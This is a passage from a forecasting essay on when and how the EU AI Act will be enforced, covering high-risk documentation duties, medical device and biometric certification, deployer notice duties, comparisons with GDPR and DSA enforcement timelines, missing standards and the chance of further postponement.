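Companies that launch a product after December 2027, or redesign an old one, are most exposed. So is a company that claims the exemption for older systems but can't show when it first sold the current version. If Cadrille were fined for a missing file, the amount would probably be tens of thousands of euros, judging by past GDPR practice, rather than the €1.2 million maximum.

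Customers may ask for documents before any authority does. In *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, Nemko Digital advises firms that build on other companies' models to check what documentation and security information their suppliers give them. Nemko sells compliance services, so it has an interest in the advice, but a company choosing between two CV-screening tools has good reason to follow it.

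### Medical devices and biometrics

Notified bodies will read the AI part of a medical device file before the device is sold, so the most likely sanction is more questions and a later certificate. At the usual pace, a manufacturer that hasn't yet sold its device needs to sign a contract with a notified body between February and July 2027 to have a certificate by 2 August 2028. Radelle should therefore apply within months.

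The main doubt is whether the AI Act's requirements will still apply directly to devices in August 2028. Under the proposed MDR revision, they wouldn't. Even without that revision, the Commission could limit the requirements under the new Article 2(13), as Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) explains. The table is based on a 45% chance that the requirements still apply directly at that date, and a 90% chance that notified bodies then report delays because of them.

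Biometric suppliers face a tighter schedule. A new face recognition system that needs an outside assessment must have its certificate by 2 December 2027. If certification takes as long as it does under the MDR, the supplier should have signed a contract with a notified body between June and November 2026. Few suppliers can have done so, since it isn't clear that any notified body has been designated for this work.

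AI Act assessments should be faster than medical device assessments, because a face recognition system needs no clinical trials. Suppliers can also easily avoid assessment by selling a first copy before the deadline and continuing to sell that version to private customers. Many probably will, and the queue may then be too short to notice. The estimate is therefore only 45%, although the bottleneck looks likely.

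Biometric suppliers already risk fines under rules other than the AI Act's documentation duties. The Act has banned some uses of biometric systems since February 2025, and data protection authorities have fined Clearview and other suppliers for years. The suppliers' next fine will probably come from a data protection authority.

### Deployers and public bodies

Deployers are the only group likely to be sanctioned under the AI Act in 2027, because their notice duties already apply and anyone can see when a notice is missing. At least one of the 27 member states will probably act against an unlabelled deepfake or a shop that reads customers' emotions without telling them. The estimate is no higher than 60% because many authorities aren't ready. The European Commission warned in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that enforcement would depend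 on member states naming their authorities and giving them enough resources.

The duties covering internal documents start later. From 2 December 2027, public bodies and some companies must assess how a high-risk system affects fundamental rights before they use it. Uuk reports that they will have to use the Commission's template and send the results to the market surveillance authority.

This makes a missing assessment unusually easy to find. Public bodies must also register their use of high-risk systems, so an official could compare the register with the assessments received and write to every council that appears on only one list. No comparable check exists for GDPR records. A first reprimand or order could come in 2028 if authorities make this comparison. If they wait for complaints, it could come in March 2029, based on the GDPR interval of 15 months. Fines on public bodies will depend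 on national law.

For most employers and banks, the GDPR is still the more immediate risk. Their data protection authority can already ask for the DPIA behind an AI tool, and Budapest Bank's €700,000 fine shows that a weak one can lead to a penalty.

### What other forecasters expected

Published forecasts of AI Act enforcement are rare. In May 2026, *Will the EU AI Act lead to an enforcement action*, a small prediction market on Manifold, gave a 63% chance of a formal action against a frontier developer that year. Formal requests for information counted, so the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic should be enough for a yes. The market seems to have leaned the right way, but its threshold was much lower than a fine.

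*Predictions 2025*, by the market research firm Forrester, forecast that a provider of generative AI would receive the first AI Act fine, soon after the duties on model providers began in August 2025. The Commission couldn't fine model providers until August 2026, so the forecast was wrong about the timing, but the first fine may still go to a generative AI provider.

Velatir's *What the first EU AI Act fine will probably look like*, a blog post by a compliance vendor, describes a hypothetical case in which the Commission fines a mid-sized technology company €15 million in 2027. That date looks unlikely because no AI Act case was open by early December 2026, and the fastest DSA fine came almost 19 months after its case opened. The amount also looks unlikely because €15 million is the legal maximum for a model provider with turnover below €500 million, and first fines under new laws have been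 well below the maximum.

### One central regulator

Much of the GDPR's delay arose because national authorities had to agree with each other. Lawfare points out that the Commission fines model providers directly, which removes that step. On this argument, fines should come sooner than under the GDPR.

Central enforcement has helped less under the DSA than one might expect. The Commission fined X 27 months after gaining the power to do so. Under the GDPR, Ireland, which had to consult other authorities, fined Twitter after 31 months, and France, acting alone, fined Google after eight. Central enforcement seems to speed up the opening of cases, but preliminary findings, replies and access to the file still take most of the time.

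The pace of enforcement also depends on staff. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that less than a third of the office worked on AI safety. Two large cases at once would probably delay both. The forecasts therefore still assume the DSA's pace, although the AI Office sent its first requests in less than half the time.

### Missing standards

A company can argue that it shouldn't be fined for poor documentation before the EU has finished the relevant standards. According to European Parliament Research, the European standards bodies missed an April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025. As of October 2026, the Commission hadn't yet requested standards for general-purpose models.

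Temu had no harmonised standard for its risk assessment either, but the Commission was still able to fine it €200 million because it could test the products and show that the assessment was wrong. A national authority could do something similar with Tamis by running identical CVs under male and female names and comparing the results with the accuracy figures in the file. That takes money and specialists, and many of the new authorities will be short of both.

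The lack of standards will probably protect companies with a mediocre file for the first year or two, but it won't protect those with no file, which is why the forecasts for Annex III systems start with missing documents.

### Pressure from the United States

Bloomberg's *Musk's X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025) called the €120 million fine lower than expected but said it would still raise tensions with the White House. The two larger DSA fines, both against Chinese-owned marketplaces, make up 86% of the total. Meta, an American company, has received preliminary findings but no DSA fine.

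Three fines are too few to show that American companies get better treatment. The cases against AliExpress and Temu involved unsafe toys and chargers, which are easier to condemn than X's misleading blue tick. X's case was also faster than AliExpress's.

Political pressure seems more likely to affect the size of a fine or encourage a settlement than to prevent a case. Both frontier developers under scrutiny are American, and the EU wants Washington's support for a global AI agreement. Uuk summarises a Financial Times report that EU leaders have hoped for more cooperation since the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterms. Without pressure from Washington, the estimated chance of a fine on a frontier developer would be about 55% instead of 45%.

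### Another postponement

The EU moved the MDR's dates three times and has already moved the AI Act's high-risk dates once, with only six days to spare. It could move them again, perhaps with as little warning, so companies may not know for certain until late November 2027 whether the December date will hold.

The table assumes a 25% chance that the Annex III date moves again. The risk isn't higher because the strongest reason for the MDR extensions doesn't apply here. Without those extensions, hospitals would have lost devices that patients needed, whereas an employer without a new CV-ranking tool can keep using the old one. Parliament and Council also chose fixed dates deliberately. Another delay is still possible because most of the standards are unfinished, and companies that have done nothing will ask for more time, as device manufacturers did.

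If the rules slipped by another 16 months, they would start in April 2029. At the GDPR's pace, the first fine imposed at least partly for a poor technical file would move from March 2029 to July 2030. The dates for model providers and for notices to the public wouldn't change, because those duties already apply.
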